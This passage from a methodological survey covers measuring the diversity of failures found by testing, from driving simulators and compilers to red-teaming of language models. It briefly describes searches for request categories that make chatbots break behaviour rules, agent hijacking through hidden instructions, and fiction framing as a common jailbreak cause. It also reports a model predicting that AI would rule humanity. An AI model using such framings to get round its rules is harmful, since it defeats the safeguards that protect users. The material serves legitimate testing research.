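A request to a language model has no fixed list of settings, so someone first has to choose the variables. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) use short descriptions as variables, such as "The query is in Chinese" or "The query asks about family roles". They call each description an attribute and a combination of attributes a category. Their method searches for categories of ordinary requests that often lead a model to break a rule about how it should behave.

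They started with 1.4 million real requests from public collections and had a language model write ten attributes for each. They then trained two generators on this data, one that generates realistic categories and one that writes requests to fit a given category. For each rule, they also trained a model to score how badly a reply breaks it.

To score a category, the researchers generate 16 requests that belong to it, send them to the model under test, and average the scores of the replies. An optional filter steers the search towards innocent questions with surprising answers by giving the lowest possible score to requests that openly ask for bad behaviour.

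They search for high-scoring categories in two ways. Category-Level RL trains the category generator by trial and error to produce more categories like those that scored well. In Query-Category Iteration, they keep the five requests that have drawn the worst replies so far and use a language model to identify what these have in common, which becomes a new category. They then try requests that match only some of the category's attributes, along with requests from random categories, and update the top five. Because the result depends heavily on where the search starts, they run 15 of these searches in parallel.

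They applied the method to seven models from 2024 and 2025, using 12 rules taken from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. In the main comparison, each search could send about 100,000 requests to the model under test. Both methods found much worse categories than random sampling did, for all 12 rules on one model and for three rules on four models. Neither was consistently better. Category-Level RL had the higher average in seven of the 12 combinations of those three rules and four models, and Query-Category Iteration in the other five.

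Some failures depended on a combination of language, format and topic. When asked about future technology, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes predicted that AI would rule humanity. Rahn and colleagues report that this was far more likely when the question was in Chinese and asked for a list in chronological order. They suspect that the model learned accidental associations from being trained on separate collections of examples. A tester who varied only the topic might see this failure occasionally without learning that the language and format made it more likely.

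The researchers also changed attributes one at a time. One category was requests in Russian for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku presented migrants as a problem in 29% of its replies to these requests. The researchers tried five alternatives for each of the four attributes, such as Ukrainian for Russian or Rome for Paris, and all 20 changes lowered the rate. So all four attributes mattered to some extent, although the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing several at once.

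Query-Category Iteration fixes the number of attributes in advance, so its categories are not good evidence that failures of language models also depend on about four or five variables. Category-Level RL has no such limit, and its best categories sometimes contained ten or more attributes. As the scores rose during training, the categories gained attributes and the requests became more alike.

One comparison used Category-Level RL and Query-Category Iteration to look for requests that would make GPT-4.1-Mini abusive. The best category from Category-Level RL had more than ten attributes, and its replies scored 9.1 on average, with a minimum of 8.4. The best category from Query-Category Iteration averaged 3.4, with scores from −3.7 to 8.7. The narrower category from Category-Level RL triggers abuse more reliably, but a tester learns less from it about where else the behaviour occurs.

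There is a hint that some attributes recur across failures. Rahn and colleagues describe 13 surprising categories, four of which involve requests for a list or a set number of points. These four cover four models and three rules. However, the researchers chose which examples to show, and people often ask chatbots for lists. To settle the question, someone would have to compare how common list requests are in harmful and harmless categories. The contrast score makes this comparison, but Rahn and colleagues do not report it.

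### Using key variables without missing other failures

Testers can spread out a search better if they know the key variables. Suppose a system has 20 variables with ten values each, and only three of the variables matter. A tester can try all 1,000 combinations of those three, but could never try all 10^20 combinations of the full 20.

Knowing which variables matter also keeps testers from overestimating how varied the failures are. Two tests picked at random will differ in about 18 of the 20 variables. Two low-sun failures with nothing else in common will still differ in about 17, so they look almost as different as two unrelated tests. Comparing only the three key variables would make the resemblance much clearer.

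Testers can also group failures by their key variables and give developers one example from each group, but these groups are only a guess at the causes. In the travel-time program from earlier, speed is the key variable in both crashes, so they would be grouped together even though their causes differ. Testers may also count one problem as two, for example if one copy of the crash on the obstacle track is explained by obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and another by 1, 5 and 6.

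The greater danger is that a tester concentrates on the known key variables and never finds failures that depend on others. If a tester of the driving assistant varies only the height of the sun, with the car driving steadily in its lane, the merging failure will not appear however many tests they run.

The tester can easily avoid this by choosing the sun's height systematically and drawing all the other conditions at random for each test. A thousand such tests have roughly the same 63% chance of including the merging failure as a thousand fully random ones, and take no more work to run. "Ignoring" a variable should therefore mean letting it vary freely and leaving it out when comparing failures.

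Variables that nobody recorded are harder to deal with. If the test log contains the time of day but not the height of the sun, the contrast score will point to early morning and evening, and a developer might look for a fault in the clock. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) describe a related problem in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type*. Some bugs depend on indirect factors, such as timing or what else the computer is doing, and tend to require more conditions to trigger than other bugs. Testing combinations of inputs systematically will expose them only if the indirect factors are present during the tests.

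The same applies to attributes of requests. Rahn and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation and asked for attributes of its tone, style, content and format, so their categories can't describe a failure that builds up over several messages, however often it occurs.

An important variable may be missing if two tests with the same recorded values give different results, or if many failures remain that no rule separates from the passes, as in NASA's simulations. Scoring the same data further is then unlikely to help much. It makes more sense to take one unexplained failure, vary things the log leaves out, and add whatever changes the result to the recorded variables.

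## How is the diversity of a set of failures measured?

Knowing the key variables helps a tester decide whether two failures are alike. To compare two search methods, the tester also needs to measure how varied a whole set of failures is. Researchers have proposed dozens of such measures, which can rank the same two sets differently because they depend on different features of the sets.

To illustrate the differences, suppose two methods each return 100 failures of the same system, and the tester knows the failure mode of every one. Both sets contain the same five modes. In the lopsided set, 96 failures belong to one mode and the other four have one each. In the even set, every mode has 20.

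### Counts, entropy and the chance of a match

The simplest measure is the number of modes, which is five for both sets. But a developer who reads ten random failures from the lopsided set has a 65% chance of seeing only one mode. With the even set, they would usually see four or five.

Entropy takes this difference into account. If p is the share of failures that belong to a mode, the entropy of the set is

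H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the modes.

The entropy H is zero when all failures share one mode and highest when they are spread evenly across modes. The exponential of H is the *effective number of modes*, the number of equally common modes that would give the same entropy. The effective number is about 1.25 for the lopsided set (H = 0.223) and 5 for the even set.

Some researchers divide H by its highest possible value so that the score runs from 0 to 1. If they calculate that maximum from the number of modes found, a set split evenly between two modes scores 1, the same as a set split evenly between fifty.

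Another option is the chance that two randomly chosen failures share a mode, Σ p². It is about 0.92 for the lopsided set and 0.20 for the even one. Subtracting it from 1 gives the Gini-Simpson index, which rises with diversity.

All of these measures need someone to sort the failures into categories first. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in material the agents read, such as emails. It classifies attacks by their consequence, the method of manipulation and where the instructions were hidden. However, if an agent obeys any instruction it finds in any document, that one tendency could produce failures in dozens of combinations of these categories.

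### Filled cells and QD-score

If testers list the possible categories in advance, they can also measure how many of them a search has reached. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, arrange attacks on language models in a grid of 14 kinds of harm by 11 styles of attack, which makes 154 cells. An *archive* stores the highest-scoring attack found for each cell. Two numbers summarise it:

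Coverage = filled cells / all cells

QD-score = Σ (best score in each filled cell).

QD stands for quality-diversity, the family of search methods that use such archives. The QD-score is similar to the earlier coverage function V, but it uses the highest severity found in each cell instead of a fixed weight per mode. Like V, it doesn't count repeats, so the lopsided and even sets get the same score if their most severe failures in each cell are equally severe.

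The QD-score combines the number of filled cells with their best scores, which a tester may want to keep separate. Five cells with a best score of 0.9 and nine cells with a best score of 0.5 both add up to 4.5. In Wang and colleagues' case, the score is the judge's probability that a reply is unsafe, so a reply that is certainly but mildly harmful can outscore one that might be very dangerous. Their formula for coverage has no minimum score, so a cell can count as filled even if its best attack barely worked. Testers who want coverage to describe failures should set a threshold first.

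The grid itself is also a choice. Merging the 11 styles into five would raise coverage without any new attack. (The next section uses a measure called Coverage Inverted Distance, which compares the failures found with a reference map of the failure region.)

### Word overlap

Many researchers avoid categories and compare the texts of the attacks directly. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a collection of reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned it into a measure of repetition by comparing each text in a set with all the others. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes this as

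Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, the rest of S), summed over the texts s in S.

A higher Self-BLEU means a more repetitive set. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts, so scoring a large set takes a lot of computation.

The length of the word sequences can change how text generators rank for repetitiveness. Zhu and colleagues compared several generators, including LeakGAN and TextGAN. LeakGAN was more repetitive than TextGAN with sequences of up to two words (0.966 against 0.942) and up to four words, but TextGAN was more repetitive with sequences of up to three.

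Self-BLEU also ranks the two example sets in the wrong order. Suppose that failures in the same mode have identical texts and that different modes share no words. BLEU counts a phrase as matched if it appears in any other text, so a text with even one copy scores 1, the value for complete repetition. Every text in the even set has a copy, so the set's Self-BLEU is 1. Four texts in the lopsided set have no copy, so that set scores 0.96 and looks slightly more diverse. Real failures are seldom exact copies, but sets of near-duplicates are close to this case.

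### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings can place two texts close together even if they share few words, provided they mean similar things. The most common measure based on them is the mean distance over all pairs of items:

mean pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs.

Here n is the number of items, and d is usually the cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for embeddings at right angles. If the distance is 0 between failures in the same mode and 1 between failures in different modes, the lopsided set scores 0.08 and the even set scores 0.81.

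That is the right order, but *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that the average becomes less sensitive as the number of modes grows. If the even set had ten modes instead of five, its score would rise only from 0.81 to 0.91. A few distant modes can also outweigh many closer ones. Two equally common modes at distance 1 give a mean of 0.51, while ten equally common modes at distance 0.5 give 0.45. A tester using this average would choose the method that found two modes over the one that found ten.

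Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on three features of a set: how many categories it contains, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the categories are. They built sets of 10,000 items with known categories, changed one feature at a time in five steps, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. No measure responded to only one of the three features.

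Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data points, but on sentences from Wikipedia its agreement with the correct order fell to about half, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its performance also depended on the embedding model. It was weak at detecting both more categories and a more even spread with one model, reasonable at both with another, and good only at detecting the more even spread with a third.

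The best all-round measure was Graph Entropy. For each item, it converts the distances to all other items into shares that add up to 1 and takes the entropy of those shares. It then adds up the entropies for all items. In the example, it gives 151 for the lopsided set and 438 for the even one.

To detect more categories, Su and colleagues recommend the mean distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, among other measures. This has the same weakness as Self-BLEU. Every failure in the even set has an identical neighbour, so that set scores 0 and the lopsided set 0.04. Wikipedia sentences rarely have near-copies, whereas the output of an efficient failure search is often full of them, so a ranking based on Wikipedia may not carry over. (Whether any of these scores track the causes of failures is a separate question, taken up in a later section.)

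### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng wanted an effective number that doesn't need categories. They start from a table K that lists the similarity of every pair of items, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. They divide the table by n and calculate its eigenvalues λ, which measure, roughly, how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares p in the entropy formula:

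Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

Two unrelated failures have eigenvalues of ½ and ½ and a score of 2. Two identical failures have eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1. Two failures with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of ¾ and ¼ and together count as about 1.75 failures.

When failures within a mode are identical and failures in different modes are completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues are the shares of the modes. The lopsided set then has a Vendi score of 1.25 and the even set has a score of 5, the same as before, but nobody had to label the failures. Doubling the number of equally common modes doubles the score.

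In practice, two failures in the same mode are rarely identical. If their similarity is 0.9 instead of 1, the lopsided set's score rises to 2.6 and the even set's to 9.1, although both still contain five modes. The Vendi score is therefore better for comparing sets under one similarity function than for estimating the number of failure modes.

*Hill numbers*, which ecologists use to count species, connect several of these measures. The Hill number of order q is

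D(q) = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

For the lopsided set, order 0 gives the plain count, 5. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of entropy, here 1.25. Order 2 gives 1 divided by the chance of a match, here 1.08. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the other orders by using eigenvalues in place of shares.

Higher orders give less weight to rare modes, which is a problem in safety testing because a mode that appears once in 100 failures may be the fatal one. Low orders can be a problem for similarity-based measures, because at order 0 any slight difference in wording can count as a new kind of failure.

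The table gives the results for the two example sets, assuming that failures in the same mode are identical, different modes are unrelated, and each mode fills one cell of a 154-cell grid with a best score of 0.9.

| Measure | Lopsided set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of modes | 5 | 5 |
| Effective number of modes, or Vendi score | 1.25 | 5 |
| Chance that two failures share a mode | 0.92 | 0.20 |
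| Mean pairwise distance | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU | 0.04 | 0 |
| Graph Entropy | 151 | 438 |
| Coverage of the grid | 3% | 3% |
| QD-score | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The two sets are equally useful to a developer who wants to know what needs fixing, provided someone picks out the four rare failures from the lopsided one. Otherwise, the even set is far more useful. It therefore makes sense to report both the number of modes and a measure of how evenly the failures are spread across them.

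### How Dynasto groups collisions

Real failures come without labels, so testers who want to count failure modes usually have to group the failures themselves. Humeniuk and colleagues, for example, used Dynasto to produce about 200 collisions per driving controller, which they sorted into about 12 groups.

To remove close copies, they describe each collision with 24 numbers that give the positions and speeds before it. They treat two collisions as the same if the straight-line distance between their lists is below a threshold, which they calibrated on the hand-sorted scenarios mentioned earlier.

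For the grouping, they replace the numbers with a code for what happened at each step. In one of their examples the codes are

0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999.

In each sequence, 6 means that the other car cut in, 7 that it braked in the same lane, 999 that the cars collided, and 0 that nothing notable happened. The distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

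They then link every collision to its most similar neighbours, weight each link by 1/(1 + distance), and run a program called Leiden on the network. Leiden searches for groups with many strong links within them and few between them. The researchers chose the number of neighbours and the distance measure using another hand-sorted set, divided into seven groups.

The edit distance can count a small delay as a bigger difference than the absence of the main event. If the other car cuts in one step later, two codes change, so the distance is 2. If it was already in the lane and never cut in, only the 6 changes, so the distance is 1. Tuning against hand-sorted scenarios may reduce this problem, but the groups still depend on how the researchers coded time.

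Leiden also puts every collision into a group. Humeniuk and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that leave many outliers for people to inspect, but a single collision with an unusual cause may end up in a large group of ordinary ones. It would make sense for safety testers to look at the least typical members of each group as well as the most typical.

The search methods compare differently when measured by groups of failures instead of total failures. For one of the two controllers, choosing starting positions with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the best scenarios so far, exposed 31% more failures than choosing them at random. Averaged over both controllers, the genetic algorithm produced only about 10% more groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

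### Inputs, outputs or causes

A diversity score depends on what the tester chooses to compare. Suppose a search finds 100 cases, on many different roads, in which low sun causes a driving assistant to fail. A measure of the inputs will rate these failures as varied, even though they all have the same cause. A measure of the outputs may do the same if the assistant sometimes brakes too late and sometimes drifts out of its lane.

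Software testers most often compare inputs and the text of tests. *Enhancing and Evaluating Software Test Case Diversity* (Elgendy, 2025) reviews 167 papers on *diversity-based testing*, in which testers use dissimilarity to create, select or order their tests. The papers apply 79 measures of similarity to 22 kinds of material. Inputs are compared in 34 papers and the text of the tests in 32, while only nine papers compare outputs and nine compare what the program did while it ran. Just two compare mutants, which are small artificial faults that researchers insert into a program and the closest thing to causes on the list.

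The most popular measures are simple. Euclidean distance, used in 35 papers, is the straight-line distance between lists of numbers. Edit distance, the measure Dynasto uses for its event codes, appears in 31. So does Jaccard distance, which compares two sets A and B:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one failure happened in rain, at night, at a junction, and another in rain, at night, on a motorway, they share two of the four features between them, so their distance is 0.5.

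Elgendy found no measure that was clearly the best. In one earlier comparison of six measures for text inputs, edit distance did best. In Elgendy's own experiments on reducing automatically generated test sets, *normalised compression distance* did best on average out of five measures. This measure compresses two tests together and checks how much longer the result is than for one test alone. If the tests have a lot in common, the second adds little length. *Test set diameter* extends the idea from pairs to a whole set, but takes more computation.

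The choice of what to compare may matter as much as the choice of formula. Elgendy also ordered tests for seven Java projects by the diversity of the tests' bytecode, the compiled form that the computer runs. Bytecode leaves out details such as comments and layout. Ordering the tests this way detected faults 2.3–7.8% better than ordering them by the diversity of their text.

Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about red teaming. They argue that attacks can differ in wording or embeddings without differing in strategy, which is why they use a grid. The grid classifies attacks by style and by kind of harm, so it too covers inputs and outputs. Failures in two different cells can still have the same cause, such as a willingness to help with anything presented as research.

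### All attempts or only the failures

A red teamer who tries 1,000 very different requests may find that 50 succeed, all because they present the request as fiction. A diversity score for all 1,000 would be high even though the 50 failures share one cause, so it is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the model has.

*OpenRT* (2026), a toolkit for red teaming, measures diversity as the mean pairwise cosine distance between successful attacks only. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses the same distance but includes every valid attack. A valid attack is 20 to 1,499 characters long and does not open with a stock refusal. The researchers compare attacks only with others aimed at the same harmful behaviour, then divide the result by the attacker's score before training. In one run, this ratio fell from 0.98 after nine rounds of training to 0.64 after 24, so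 the attacks had become much more similar.

Including unsuccessful attacks makes sense there, since the question is whether training narrows the range of attacks the attacker produces. Someone who wants to learn about the system under test should restrict the measure to failures and report how many there were, because two successful attacks with nothing in common will score higher than 200 that cover twenty modes.

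In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) mix the two approaches. They have a language model rewrite attacks from the point of view of invented people, and measure word overlap among the rewritten attacks. For successful attacks, they subtract the embedding of the original request from that of the rewritten one, and measure how much these differences vary. This is meant to compare the changes and ignore what the rewritten requests share with their originals.

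When the invented person was a stay-at-home mother, the word-based score was 0.60, slightly below the 0.61 of the method without personas, but the embedding-based score was the highest in the study, at 1.85 against 1.65. The two scores use different representations and were calculated on different sets of attacks, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Calculating both on the same successful attacks would have helped to answer this.

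### Sets of different sizes

Larger sets of failures contain more modes, even when the same search method produces them. Suppose a method draws 96% of its failures from one mode and 1% from each of four others. On average, ten failures will contain 1.4 modes, 100 will contain 3.5, and 500 will contain almost five. A tester who compared the first ten failures with the full 500 would wrongly conclude that the method had become more varied.

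Set size affects the other measures in different ways. A larger set gives each text more chances of a match, so Self-BLEU tends to rise and the set looks more repetitive. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that Zhu and colleagues did not make clear how many sentences they used, and itself compares each of 1,000 sentences with the other 999. Mean pairwise distance does not change with set size on average, as long as no item is compared with itself.

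Su and colleagues warn that Graph Entropy and several other measures are sums that grow with the number of items, so they kept all their sets at 10,000 items. In our example, adding an exact copy of every failure to the lopsided set raises its Graph Entropy from 151 to 442, above the even set's 438, even though the copies add no diversity. Its Vendi score stays at 1.25 because copying every failure leaves the shares unchanged.

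The usual remedy, which ecologists call *rarefaction*, is to randomly cut the larger set down to the size of the smaller one. Suppose method A returns 500 failures, with 480 from one mode and five from each of four others, while method B returns 50 failures from four modes. A has found more modes in total, but random samples of 50 of its failures contain only about 2.6 modes on average, compared with B's four.

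The sets being compared don't always need to be the same size, though. Humeniuk and colleagues gave every method 4,000 test runs, so a method that found more failures also had more chances to find new groups. That is fair if the number of test runs is the main constraint. But if developers have time to read only 50 failures and nobody can sort them beforehand, B is the better choice, even though A found one more mode.

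## Does spreading out the test inputs find more kinds of failure?

The most obvious way to look for different failures is to run tests that differ from one another. If failing inputs lie close together, so do passing ones, and a test close to one that passed will probably pass too. Several testing methods use this idea, and some work well, but in one set of experiments random testing covered the failures better than a search designed to spread out its tests.

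### Blocks, strips and points

Software testers sort failure regions into three shapes. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) illustrates them with short faulty programs that take two numbers, X and Y. The first program should double X when both numbers are between 0 and 10, but the programmer forgot the doubling, so the failures fill a square, or *block*. The second should switch formulas at Y = 1, but the programmer typed 0. Every input with Y between 0 and 1 gives a wrong answer, whatever X is, and the failures form a long, thin *strip*. The third wrongly subtracts instead of adding when X and Y are both multiples of four. Its failures are isolated *points* all over the input space, like the wrong years in the earlier calendar program.

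Spreading tests out helps most when failures form blocks. It helps little when they are scattered points, because a passing test then gives almost no information about whether nearby inputs fail. Points seem to be the least common shape. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of control software for nuclear reactors in which virtually every defect produced a single connected patch of failures. This evidence comes from programs that process numbers, so it may not hold for text inputs.

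### Adaptive random testing

*Adaptive random testing* keeps the randomness but spaces the tests more evenly. The tester picks the first test at random. For every later test, they:

1. draw several candidates at random, usually ten;
2. measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest test already run;
3. run the candidate for which that distance is largest, and discard the rest.

Suppose a program takes a number between 0 and 100 and fails on a stretch ten units long, which could be anywhere in that range. Tests at 20 and 90 have passed. The tester draws 25, 55 and 84 as candidates for the next test. They are 5, 35 and 6 units from the nearest earlier test, so the tester runs 55, the farthest. Given the two passes, 55 has a 14% chance of failing, compared with 7% for 25 and 9% for 84, because the earlier tests ruled out many of the stretches that contain 25 or 84.

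The rule can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose 55 passes and the next candidates are 2, 58 and 72. The tester runs 2, which is 18 units from its nearest neighbour. But 2 has only a 3% chance of failing, because few ten-unit stretches include a point so close to the edge. Candidate 72 is 17 units from its nearest neighbour and has a 17% chance of failing.

The inventors first tried the method on 12 numerical programs into which they had inserted errors. In most cases, it needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. Other ways of spreading tests, such as rejecting any test too close to an earlier one, did about as well, and none cut the number of tests by much more than 50%.

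*An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (Chen and Merkel, 2008) gives a mathematical reason for this ceiling. Suppose a tester knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region but not its location. The tester does best by laying a regular grid over the input space and running the grid points in any order. In the example above, the grid could be the points 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. One of the ten will fail, and it is equally likely to come at any place in the order, so the tester needs 5.5 tests on average. Random testing needs 10. Without information about location, no method can cut the average by more than half, and the same limit holds if there are several regions.

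On average, random testing needs about 1,000 tests to find the driving assistant's merging failure, so a method that only spreads its tests needs at least 500. Spreading the tests won't reduce repeats of the low-sun failure, since about 4% of evenly spaced tests still fall in the low-sun region. In the best case, if the merging region had a shape that a grid of 1,000 tests could not miss, spreading would raise the chance of finding it from 63% to 100%.

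These results concern the time to a first failure, and the evidence on kinds of failure is less direct. Chen, Kuo and Liu found that adaptive random testing reaches more of a program's code than random testing does with the same number of tests. That should help expose more kinds of failure, although a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault.

### What the distances cost

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in a paper also called *Adaptive random testing*, object that counting tests ignores the time it takes to choose them. With ten candidates per test, choosing 100 tests takes about 50,000 distance calculations, and choosing a million takes about 5 trillion. Random testing could use that time to run more tests.

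Arcuri and Briand compared random testing with adaptive random testing on 3,727 programs with small artificial errors, using almost ten trillion tests. On a simple program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when both methods ran the same small number of tests, the adaptive one was only slightly more likely to find a failure. Arcuri and Briand also criticize earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs that failed unrealistically often. If a program fails often, the tester needs few tests, so the distance calculations take little time.

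In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) agreed with the critics that total time matters more than the number of tests. Meyer's group had adapted the method to object-oriented programs, where it usually needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault. But Meyer distrusted any conclusion based on artificial errors, because they tend to resemble typing mistakes, whereas the interesting bugs come from mistakes in reasoning. This objection also weakens the original case for the method, since those 12 programs contained artificial errors too.

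Later researchers have reduced the computation needed. Huang and colleagues sort the earlier tests into buckets so that nearby tests usually share one, then look for a candidate's nearest neighbour only in its own bucket. In simulations and on more than 30 real programs, this found failures about as well as the original method and took less computation. However, they compared it mainly with other adaptive methods, so Arcuri and Briand's argument for plain random testing still holds where tests are very fast.

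The time spent choosing spread-out tests matters much less when the tests themselves are slow. Choosing 2,000 scenarios for a driving simulator takes about 20 million distance calculations, which take seconds, while the simulations can take hours. Tests of language models are also expensive, because every reply costs money and needs judging. Yoon and Feldt (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried the method on prompt templates, which are texts with gaps that an application fills in before sending them to a model. They chose tests using the distance between texts and the results of earlier tests. This let them find failures on a smaller budget and produced more varied replies.

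### Leaving features out

A tester can vary the program that generates the tests rather than measuring distances. Testers usually let every random test use every feature, so that any combination is possible. In *Swarm Testing*, Groce, Zhang and colleagues (2012) instead create many configurations of the generator, toss a coin to decide whether each configuration may use each feature, and divide the testing time equally among the configurations.

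Their simplest example is a stack, a list where a program can add an item ("push") or remove the latest one ("pop"). The stack crashes if it has to hold more than 32 items. A generator that picks pushes and pops with equal probability can produce a test that triggers the crash, but the pops keep emptying the stack, so only about one test in 370,000 does. With swarm testing, a third of the tests contain only pushes, and about one test in 16 triggers the crash.

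A feature can also make failures harder to find by taking up room in the test. If a test has 200 steps and half of them do something irrelevant, only 100 are left to trigger a failure.

To see whether this helps with real software, the researchers tested 17 versions of five C compilers for a week on each of two machines. Both machines used Csmith, a generator of random C programs that its developers had tuned by hand for years. One ran the default configuration, with all features switched on, and the other used 1,000 swarm configurations.

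Swarm testing found 104 distinct crashes, 42% more than the default's 73, even though it produced fewer crashing programs (15,851 against 22,691). That is about 150 crashing programs for each distinct crash, compared with about 310 for the default. Part of the gain came from speed, because programs with fewer features compile faster and the machine running swarm testing got through 40% more programs. Swarm testing was still significantly better after the researchers corrected for the number of programs.

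They counted two crashes of the same compiler version as distinct if the error messages differed. This can count one bug several times if it persists across versions with slightly different messages. But when they counted only crashes from the buggiest version of each compiler, the lead grew to 56 crashes against 37.

Testers would have struggled to get the same gain by choosing better features. Pointers (variables that hold a memory address) made about a third of the crashes more likely and about 40% of them less likely, so a tester who always included them or always left them out would have missed some bugs. The researchers had reported about 400 compiler bugs by then and still could not predict which features would matter most.

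Swarm testing can also miss bugs that need many features at once. If a bug needs ten particular features, a configuration includes all of them with probability 1/1,024, and there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 configurations will. The default configuration also found 16 crashes that swarm testing missed. A tester can reduce this risk by including the default among the configurations.

Driving tests could work the same way. If a simulated car keeps stopping for pedestrians, it may rarely reach a merge, so leaving pedestrians out of half the configurations could expose more merging failures.

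### Searching for danger and variety together

Unlike the methods so far, evolutionary search uses how close each test came to failure. It can therefore beat the limit that Chen and Merkel proved, but it also tends to find the same failure repeatedly. An obvious remedy is for the search to reward variety as well as danger.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, did this with INDAGO-Nexus, a tool for testing controllers trained by trial and error. It extends INDAGO, an earlier tool that trains a small neural network on records of the controller's training to predict which scenarios will make the controller fail. The search can then examine many scenarios without running the simulator.

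INDAGO-Nexus starts from scenarios in which the controller failed during training, and repeatedly recombines and alters them. It gives each new scenario one score for its predicted chance of failure and another for its distance from the scenarios already chosen. One scenario *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The scenarios that no other dominates form the *Pareto front*, which contains the best available trade-offs between the two scores. When the front stops improving, the tool adds one scenario from it to the chosen list and starts again with a new population of scenarios. It runs only the chosen scenarios in the simulator.

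Bartlett and colleagues compared the two tools on three controllers, with 50 runs each. To count distinct failures, they grouped the failing runs by what the controller did, such as the path the car took. The figures are medians.

| Controller | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 3 | 5.5 |
| Parking car | 5 | 7 |
| Walking humanoid robot | 1 | 1 |

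The gains were 83% for the self-driving car and 40% for the parking car. In the parking test, INDAGO-Nexus found more distinct failures even though it found fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5). There was no gain for the robot. Both tools found only one or two failures per run in that test, which left little room for variety. The researchers also described each fall only by the robot's vertical movement, so different ways of falling may have looked alike.

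More varied inputs may not have caused the improvement. In the parking test, the failing scenarios were much more varied than INDAGO's. In the driving test they were slightly less varied, but the car failed in more ways. The results also depended on which scenario the tool chose from the Pareto front. When it always chose the most dangerous one, it found only three or four distinct parking failures, fewer than INDAGO. It did better when it chose the best compromise between the two scores.

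Researchers have since seen a similar trade-off in software built on language models. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tested five such systems. In all five, a search that rewarded variety found fewer failures but a broader range of failure types than one that didn't.

### The Pareto argument

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that this kind of search is bound to miss much of the failing area. One of their examples is an industrial automated parking system, tested with a pedestrian walking into the car's path. The search looks for tests in which the car comes as close to the pedestrian as possible, at as high a speed as possible. A test counts as a failure if the car gets too close while moving too fast.

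On a graph of closeness against speed, the failures fill an area, while the Pareto front is a curve along the outer edge of that area. A car passing dangerously close at 1.5 metres per second is a failure, but if the car could pass equally close at 2.5 metres per second, the slower case is dominated and the search moves on from it. Sorokin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the inputs. If the failing inputs fill a volume, those on the Pareto front form at most a surface, so they cannot cover the volume well.

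The argument is about where a search ends up, but the search passes through other failures on the way, and a tester can keep them all. Rewarding novelty also moves the front each time the search finds another failure, so successive fronts could together fill much more of the area, though this has to be checked by experiment.

### Coverage Inverted Distance

To run such an experiment, Sorokin and colleagues needed a map of the failures a search should have found. They tested the system at every point of a fine grid and kept the points that failed. If Z is this reference set and A is the set of failures a search has found, then

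CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) Σ (distance from z to the nearest member of A), summed over the points z in Z.

CID stands for *Coverage Inverted Distance*, and lower values are better. Suppose the reference failures are at 10, 11, 12, 80, 81 and 82. A search that finds only 11 and 81 has a CID of 0.67. A search that finds 100 failures, all between 10 and 12, has a CID of about 34.5 because none of them is near 80, 81 or 82. Finding more failures in the same place barely changes the score.

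CID requires many simulated runs because of its grid. The parking system has only three inputs (the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and when the pedestrian sets off), but its grid took 15,625 runs. Sorokin and colleagues therefore recommend CID for comparing search methods, not for routine testing.

CID also measures the area covered, not the number of failure modes. In the driving assistant, the merging region makes up about 2% of the failing area, so a search that covered the low-sun failures thoroughly but missed the merging failures could still get a good score.

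### Random testing covers more

Sorokin and colleagues compared random testing with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm that searches for the Pareto front, and with a diversified version of NSGA-II that rewards distance from earlier finds and replaces some of the weakest candidates with random ones. They ran the parking system 2,000 times with each method, and repeated the experiment ten times for each of three definitions of failure. The table gives the average CID.

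| Share of the grid that fails | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.073 |
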